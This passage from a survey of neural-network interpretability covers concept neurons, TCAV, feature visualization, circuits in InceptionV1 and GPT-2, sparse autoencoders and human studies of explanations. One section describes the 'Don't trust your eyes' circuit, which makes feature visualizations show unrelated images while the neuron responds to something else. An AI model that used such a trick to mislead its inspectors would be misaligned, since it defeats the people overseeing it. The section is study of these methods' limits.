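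Switching off tree neurons removed trees from generated pictures of churches and left the buildings in place. In the 2020 follow-up, switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees, out of 512 in the layer, reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the generator filled in walls and windows. Almost half the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also contribute to trees.

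Some objects were harder to remove. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 neurons erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Whether an object could be added depended on the surroundings. Forcing 20 door neurons on added a door to a wall, in a style that suited the building, but almost never added one to the sky or a tree.

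The method could also repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 neurons that were active where pictures had visible flaws. After the researchers switched these off, raters found the new pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. When the researchers switched off 20 random neurons instead, the figure was 49.9%.

In the 2020 study, the classifier had most of its object neurons in the last convolutional layer, while the generator had most of them in its middle layers. The generator also had more neurons for parts of objects than for whole objects. In the best-matched layer of a generator of kitchen images, 41 neurons matched parts and 19 matched whole objects.

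The researchers also removed neurons from the classifier. The four most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important neurons lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers instead kept only those 20 neurons and removed the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the effects on new ones, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images.

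### Neurons in language models

Text has no regions to outline, so researchers matched neurons in language models to concepts in other ways. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained a linear classifier on the network's representations to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, and one neuron's weight stood out. A simple cutoff on this neuron's value classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons.

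Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, which made the reviews favorable or unfavorable, respectively. This is better evidence than the accuracy because it shows that the network's own output depends on the neuron. Even so, negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. The researchers could not say why the network represented sentiment in a single neuron. One possibility was that recurrent networks of this type multiply activations neuron by neuron, which may lead them to give each neuron its own meaning.

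Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for important neurons without any labels. They assumed that if a property matters for translation, separately trained models will each develop a neuron for it. They trained 18 recurrent models with 500 neurons in each layer, 15 that translated English into one of five languages and three that only copied English. One of their rankings scores each neuron by its closest match in any other model:

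score(neuron) = highest |correlation| with any neuron in another model

In an English-to-Spanish model, setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered it by 2 to 3. Many of the top neurons had simple functions. A word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variation in one neuron's activation. Others were active inside parentheses, or were positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense verbs.

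The tense neuron came from a model that translated into Arabic. Its best matches in two other such models had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57, compared with 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03 in the three copying models, ignoring the sign. This suggests that the models learned to track tense because translation requires it. The researchers could alter the tense, number and gender in translations by changing individual neurons, with varying success.

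Some important information, however, was spread across combinations of neurons. Another ranking scored these combinations, and removing just the top five lowered the BLEU score by 15 points. These combinations mostly identified particular words.

Probes can also help find the neurons for a chosen concept. According to Barez and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) automatically ranked neurons by a probe's weights, much as Radford and colleagues had found the sentiment neuron. Such a ranking can be misleading because a probe may rely on neurons that the model ignores. *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists control tasks and the removal of neurons among the ways to evaluate these methods.

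### Concept activation vectors

A concept may correspond to a combination of neurons, which means a direction in a layer's representation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by collecting pictures of it, then measured how much a classifier's answer depends on it. To test whether stripes matter for recognizing zebras, they would:

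1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate their representations in one layer.
3. Take the direction in which the classifier's score for "striped" rises fastest, scaled to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the network's zebra score h changes when the representation moves slightly in this direction.
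5. Count how often the score rises.

sensitivity = (gradient of h) · v

TCAV score = zebra pictures with positive sensitivity / all zebra pictures

The first three steps are the same as for a linear probe. The gradient adds information about the network's own prediction. Suppose the layer has two neurons, v is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
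|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs, so it would be the same if stripes had a tiny effect on the first three pictures and a huge one on the last.

A high score can also arise by chance. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. If the gradients of all zebra pictures point in nearly the same direction, almost every vector scores close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures for comparison. They kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5, the value they assumed for a meaningless concept. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this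 test. In every layer where the concepts passed, stripes were the most important texture for zebras.

Other results for InceptionV1 and Inception v3 were just as sensible. Red mattered for fire engines, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Some results revealed biases in the training data. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and "ping-pong ball" was linked to a particular race. With only 30 pictures per concept, the method also found that arms mattered for recognizing dumbbells.

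Kim and colleagues then tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the image itself. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy. Fifty people who saw maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad instead correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

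The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 also scored fairly high, which could explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the network to give this sign less importance for grade 1, but the team did not try to correct it, so the explanation remained untested.

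A vector can also reflect things that often appear with the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because CEOs wear suits. If most of the striped pictures were taken outdoors, the "striped" vector might partly represent "outdoors". Repeating the test with different random pictures would not reveal this, because the striped pictures stay the same.

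### The dispute over single neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) questioned whether neurons with a clear preference deserve so much attention. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and removed more and more neurons from each. The five networks that did best on new photographs withstood this better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorized random labels were also more easily damaged than networks trained on correct ones. A network that memorizes each example probably uses more of its capacity, so removing any part is more likely to harm its performance.

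They also measured how strongly each neuron prefers one category:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and r is its average activation for all the others. A neuron's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it would do. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective neurons tended to be less important. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods focused on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

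This conflicts less with Network Dissection than it seems to, because selectivity for a category is different from responding to a recognizable feature. A neuron that responded equally to fur on cats, dogs, deer and horses, and to nothing else in CIFAR-10, would have a selectivity of only 0.5, although its meaning is clear. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features. They also judged damage by accuracy over all categories together, which can hide a neuron's importance. In the ski resort experiment, removing 20 neurons ruined the network's recognition of one category but changed overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. In that network, neurons important to many categories matched concepts better than neurons important to one or none.

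### Names that depend on the data

Automatic labeling can only give a neuron a name from a fixed list. In a network that generates pictures of living rooms, Bau and colleagues found a neuron that consistently marked the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, but their program had no label for such bars. The program named another neuron "ceiling", while people named it "sofa" after looking at the 20 pictures that activated it most. The program had used 1,000 pictures, and in many of them the neuron activated at the ceiling. A single name also leaves out the other concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to.

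The choice of dataset can affect a neuron's apparent meaning even more. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the smaller BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

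To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Highest score on a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random choice | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random sentences rarely shared a pattern, so the patterns were real, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbors, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbors in each. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four datasets.

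The result appears to contradict the rotation test, in which random directions in AlexNet matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. The two studies used different networks and different measures, so both findings may be right. It is also much easier to find a pattern shared by ten sentences than a match with labeled regions across a whole collection of images.

Some directions in BERT did keep their meaning across datasets. In any one dataset, for 23% to 30% of the tested neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Such a trend appeared in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages for 7.4% of the pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

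### Concept directions in 2025 and 2026

The idea that models represent concepts as directions has outlasted the search for one neuron per concept. In 2026, Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses as the "linear representation hypothesis". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a single framework for neurons, concept activation vectors, linear probes and two newer tools, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a layer's activations into separate features that people can interpret.

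Kim and colleagues started from a concept and looked for its direction. Sparse autoencoders reverse this procedure by producing a large set of directions, and researchers must then work out what each one means. Network Dissection addressed the same problem for neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. They also list known problems, including duplicate features, concepts that split into several features, and features that change when training starts from different random values.

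The warning about datasets still applies as well, since the 2025 probes for harmful requests also relied on directions that failed on new collections.

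## Feature visualization and the first circuits in image models

Feature visualization generates a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active. Researchers can also search a collection for the pictures that most activate the neuron, but these can suggest different meanings depending on the collection. A generated picture can separate what activates the neuron from things that merely appear alongside it in photographs. Between 2017 and 2021, the Distill group used generated pictures to label neurons in InceptionV1, then tried to read the weights between the labeled neurons as a program.

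### Creating a picture for a neuron

Unlike training, feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image x:

new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here a is the neuron's activation, averaged over all positions in the picture, and η is the step size.

Following the gradient can produce an impossible input, as the first film-review network shows. A review with three praising words and one insult gives neuron A an activation of 1, and the gradient is 1 for praising words and −2 for insults. A step of size 1 along the gradient raises the activation to 6, but the new input has four praising words and minus one insult.

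*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that optimizing an image to activate a neuron, without other constraints, produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that fool a classifier. The cause is only partly understood, but one factor is that some layers skip positions or merge neighboring ones, which puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

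Researchers therefore constrain the picture. One way is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels:

objective = a(x) − λ × Σ over neighboring pixels of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3λ, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of only λ. The penalty suppresses fine stripes but also discourages genuine edges. A second method shifts, rotates or resizes the picture at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. A third uses an image generator and searches only among the pictures it can produce. These look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

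Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied random changes to the picture and adjusted it as a sum of wave patterns instead of pixel by pixel. Most of their pictures took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

A single picture can still give too narrow an impression of what a neuron responds to. One neuron's picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dog heads. The researchers then created several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon with a similar color and texture. The reward for variety can also add irrelevant details, so the pictures need checking against photographs.

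### Activation atlases

Pictures of single neurons do not show which neurons are active together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, visualized combinations that occur in real photographs. They built an atlas of a layer as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
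2. Arrange the million vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Create a picture for each average and label it with the category it supports most, estimated by multiplying activations by gradients.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, and then to sand and water.

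Atlases limited to two categories suggested mistakes the network might make. In an atlas comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Another comparison suggested that the network used features of steam locomotives to recognize scuba divers' air tanks, and a third suggested that noodles would make a frying pan look like a wok to the network.

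The researchers then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The network changed its classification to the predicted category for about two in five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. The atlas thus helped predict the network's behavior, although a person selected the comparisons and some yielded no working patch. Patches that a program optimizes to fool a network work much more reliably. Atlases also depend on the settings used to draw them, and averaging within a cell can hide important features.

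### The three claims of "Zoom In"

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction in a layer's representation, often a single neuron, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

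To support the first claim, the researchers described neurons that respond to curves, to dog heads at any angle, and to places where fine detail meets a smooth area. The last kind probably helps the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected to find this kind, so they were not just confirming their own guesses.

"Zoom In" based its second claim, that features connect to form circuits, on a few circuits traced through the weights. For its third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different models, it offered only what it called anecdotal evidence. It reported curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image models, including AlexNet and residual networks, but did not systematically compare the circuits. Correlated neurons in two networks would not be enough to show that both detect the same feature, because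 a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would also be correlated.

### Curve detectors

The most thoroughly studied neurons were ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
2. Photographs that activate a detector strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
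3. Computer-drawn curves activate it only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. As a photograph rotates, one detector becomes inactive and the next becomes active.
5. The weights leading into a detector describe a sensible way to detect curves.
6. Later neurons use the detectors to recognize shapes with curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights set by hand according to this explanation produce similar detectors.

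Strong activations were easier to explain than weak ones. A member of the group labeled more than 800 pictures without seeing how strongly each one activated a curve detector. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the detector's total activation. Some of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that he had missed, but the detector may also respond weakly to other things.

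The fifth kind of evidence comes from reading the weights. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and a separate 5-by-5 grid of weights connects it to each of them. The table shows a simplified 3-by-3 grid for an arch.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the earlier detector has an activation of 1 at the top center, middle left and middle right, where an arch would be, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it has the same activation all along the top row, the sum is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. In InceptionV1, the positive weights also form the shape of the curve. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the curve, so those detectors inhibit the neuron. A differently oriented curve detector has a rotated version of this pattern of weights,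 so understanding one detector helps greatly in understanding the others.

This interpretation is simplified because the displayed weights combine two steps of the network and leave out a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also left many smaller weights unexplained.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a new network by hand so that lines and simple curves combined into larger curves. They did not train the network or copy InceptionV1's weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The hand-built detectors responded much like the originals to drawn curves with a range of sizes and orientations. This shows that the proposed method is enough to detect such curves, but the original neurons may also have other functions,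 and they cope better with varied colors and textures.

### Dogs, cars and polysemantic neurons

A longer circuit recognizes dog heads across four layers. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and right, and they inhibit each other before a later neuron combines them. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the circuit.

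A neuron in mixed4c, a later layer, responds to cars. It has positive weights from window detectors at the top of the area it covers and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and has no comparable car detector.

Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs with floppy ears and another to dogs with pointed ears, and both respond to cars. A later neuron could compute

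car = ReLU(first neuron + second neuron − 1)

A car activates both neurons, (1, 1), and gives a result of 1, while either kind of dog alone activates only one, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and gives a result of 0. So two neurons can represent three things. The method fails if both kinds of dog appear in the same place, because they also produce (1, 1). Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together.

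InceptionV1 contains polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. Feature visualization showed that this neuron responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Such neurons were a serious obstacle to interpreting a network one neuron at a time. A positive weight from the floppy-ear neuron could help recognize dogs, cars or both, so the weight has no single meaning. Even labeling every neuron could miss some features, since they might exist only as small contributions to many neurons. Olah listed these hidden features as an open question in 2020.

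### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what activates a neuron. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the one that strongly activated it. To help them, they saw examples of what activated the neuron most and least, which were either feature visualizations or other photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

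| Examples shown | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment, nine most and nine least activating | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment, one most activating | 64 | 73 |

The visualizations helped people, but ordinary photographs helped them more. In the first experiment, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second, which had 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people.

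The comparison favors photographs in one respect, because the images people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation should help people judge photographs, since those are what the network normally processes. The task was also easy, because the two choices came from opposite extremes of activation. The results do not show whether either kind of example helps with moderate activations, or whether visualizations help distinguish a neuron's real trigger from something that often accompanies it.

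### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a model's owner can control what feature visualizations show. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 so that a neuron would respond to feathers in photographs but produce pictures of donuts. It combines a donut neuron D and a feather neuron F with a classifier E, which gives 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during visualization:

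A = ReLU(D − k × E) + ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, the first part is 0 and A equals F, while during visualization the second part is 0 and A equals D. With these circuits throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another version made the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

Few networks contain a deliberate trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the normal InceptionV1. They visualized the output neuron for each category and compared the activations that these visualizations and photographs produced in earlier layers. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat photograph differed from those for the cat visualization about as much as from those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore seems to reach the answer "cat" differently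 for the visualization than for a photograph.

They also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activations do not generally determine how a neuron responds to other images. Suppose an activation depends on one input between 0 and 1. The functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at 0.6 the first gives 0.6 and the second gives about 0.006. The theorem shows that visualizations of these extremes cannot guarantee correct predictions about other images, but it does not establish how often they mislead in practice.

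Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form ideas, not to confirm them, and combining it with other methods, as the case for curve detectors already does. Their test also covered only the output neurons, so it casts more doubt on visualizations presented without other evidence than on the curve circuit.

### Selected cases in one network

Critics also suspected that researchers had published only the neurons that made sense. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between people's scores on neurons selected for clear visualizations and their scores on neurons chosen at random. With ten participants, the study could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that the published pictures were not far from typical.

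It remained unclear whether the circuits were representative. In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Features in these layers are simple, and the estimate relies on the group's own judgment. The circuits studied in detail involved far fewer neurons, all in this one model from 2014. Olah said that nobody yet fully understood any network of real complexity, and that some game-playing models seemed to have few meaningful features.

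The small scope helped, because a claim about a few weights is easy to test by changing them. The curve and dog circuits are good evidence that trained weights can contain understandable algorithms, but weak evidence that most of a network consists of such algorithms.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Later researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate features that share neurons. The method rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of feature directions dᵢ:

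x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, and fᵢ is how active feature i is. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ × Σ fᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features. In the example above, the activations (1, 1) could represent one car or two dogs. If b is zero, a single car feature with the direction (1, 1) adds about 1.41λ to the penalty, while two dog features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) add 2λ, so training pushes the autoencoder to use the car feature.

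In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. The autoencoder found features that filled several of the gaps between the orientations covered by the original curve detectors. It also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations into two features that responded to one curve each and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was partly an error of the autoencoder. Gorton presented these as selected examples, so the criticism about hand-picked cases applies to them too.

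### Circuits in language models

Work on circuits moved to language models after 2020. Barez and colleagues link the Distill articles to studies of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already encountered. Tracing circuits by hand was too slow for large models, and *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) argues that researchers need programs to find both the features and the connections. One such program removes all of a model's connections except those that a task needs. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced circuit tracing, which replaces a model's neurons with sparse features and estimates how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the answer.

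It is unclear whether such programs find the only circuit for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". They kept a small set of connections between attention heads and other components, and set the contributions of the rest to zero. They then searched again, penalizing the reuse of connections from the first circuit.

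| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, 4.1% of those that appear in either. Only 11 connections appeared in every one of 20 circuits, which averaged more than 99% accuracy. Chen and colleagues concluded that a circuit is one of many possible explanations of how a model does a task.

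However, GPT-2 may not normally use the circuits as independent ways of doing the task. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second's connections in place, but the model then does no better than guessing between the two names. The second circuit evidently works when everything else is switched off, which never happens in normal use.

The overlap between circuits also depends on how much of the model's behavior they must reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their connections when the circuits only had to favor the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from requiring them to reproduce very little of what the model does.

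## Did explanations help people predict, check or correct models?

Most of the tests so far compared explanations with the models they describe. Researchers also tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, notice its mistakes or decide whether to use it. The two kinds of test can give different results, because an unfaithful explanation may still be useful, as Jacovi and Goldberg had pointed out, and a faithful one doesn't help a person who misreads it.

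### Predicting the model's answers

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output for new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing this in 2017, but people can pass a careless test without understanding the model. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so people who see it next to the test question can copy that estimate. And if the model is usually right, people can score well by answering the question themselves.

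Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to avoid both problems. They chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Their forward test had four steps:

1. A person studies 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. The person predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The person studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
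4. The person predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction very probably stays the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that flip the prediction. Prototype is a separate model that classifies an input by its most similar typical case and shows that case to the user. Composite combines LIME with these three. The models in the study classified film reviews as positive or negative, and census records by whether the person earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least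 one course in computer science or statistics.

The table shows how many percentage points people gained with explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
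| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test produced statistically significant gains. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed real benefits. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains.

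Explanations could omit what users needed to predict how a model would respond to an edited input. In one example, a model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the rating became negative. Anchor had explained the original rating with the rule that the review contains "bittersweet". Users could infer from this rule when the rating would stay positive, but not what would happen without the word. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct when users were asked to predict the new rating.

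People also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both kinds of data, although Composite did not clearly improve predictions on either. Users' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model's output.

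### Language models as test subjects

Because such studies are expensive, researchers have begun to use language models in place of people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave four language models explanations of a text classifier and had them predict its output. The classifier had mislabelled half the test texts, so a language model that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Yet when given only the category names, without examples or explanations, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a language model has to choose the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of the mislabelled texts.

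Explanations added little to this. The gains were small for three of the four language models, and the pattern was reversed for the fourth. In a task that required telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "professor", but both led to the same average score, 71.2%. The clearest gains came when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

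Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" forces the language model to use the explanations, but an explanation can then help just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a fake method that does only this. It beat all the real concept-based methods, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

### Following a model's advice

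People usually have the model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. The table lists four of these studies.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
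| Predicting income category, accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition, accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen, ranking score (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

People did better with the AI's help than alone, but the AI did even better by itself. In such cases, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will improve their results, whether or not it improves their understanding.

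Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or phrases picked by a person. For the logic questions, it was a written argument.

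In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME highlights supporting that answer. Phrases picked by a person worked no better than the AI's own highlights.

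The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but for beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to recognize, which may have taught them to be careful.

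Showing people the model did not solve the problem either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices using a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either the whole calculation or only its result. Everything else was the same, including the model's predictions for nearly all the apartments.

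People who could see the two-feature model's calculation were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose calculation was hidden, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

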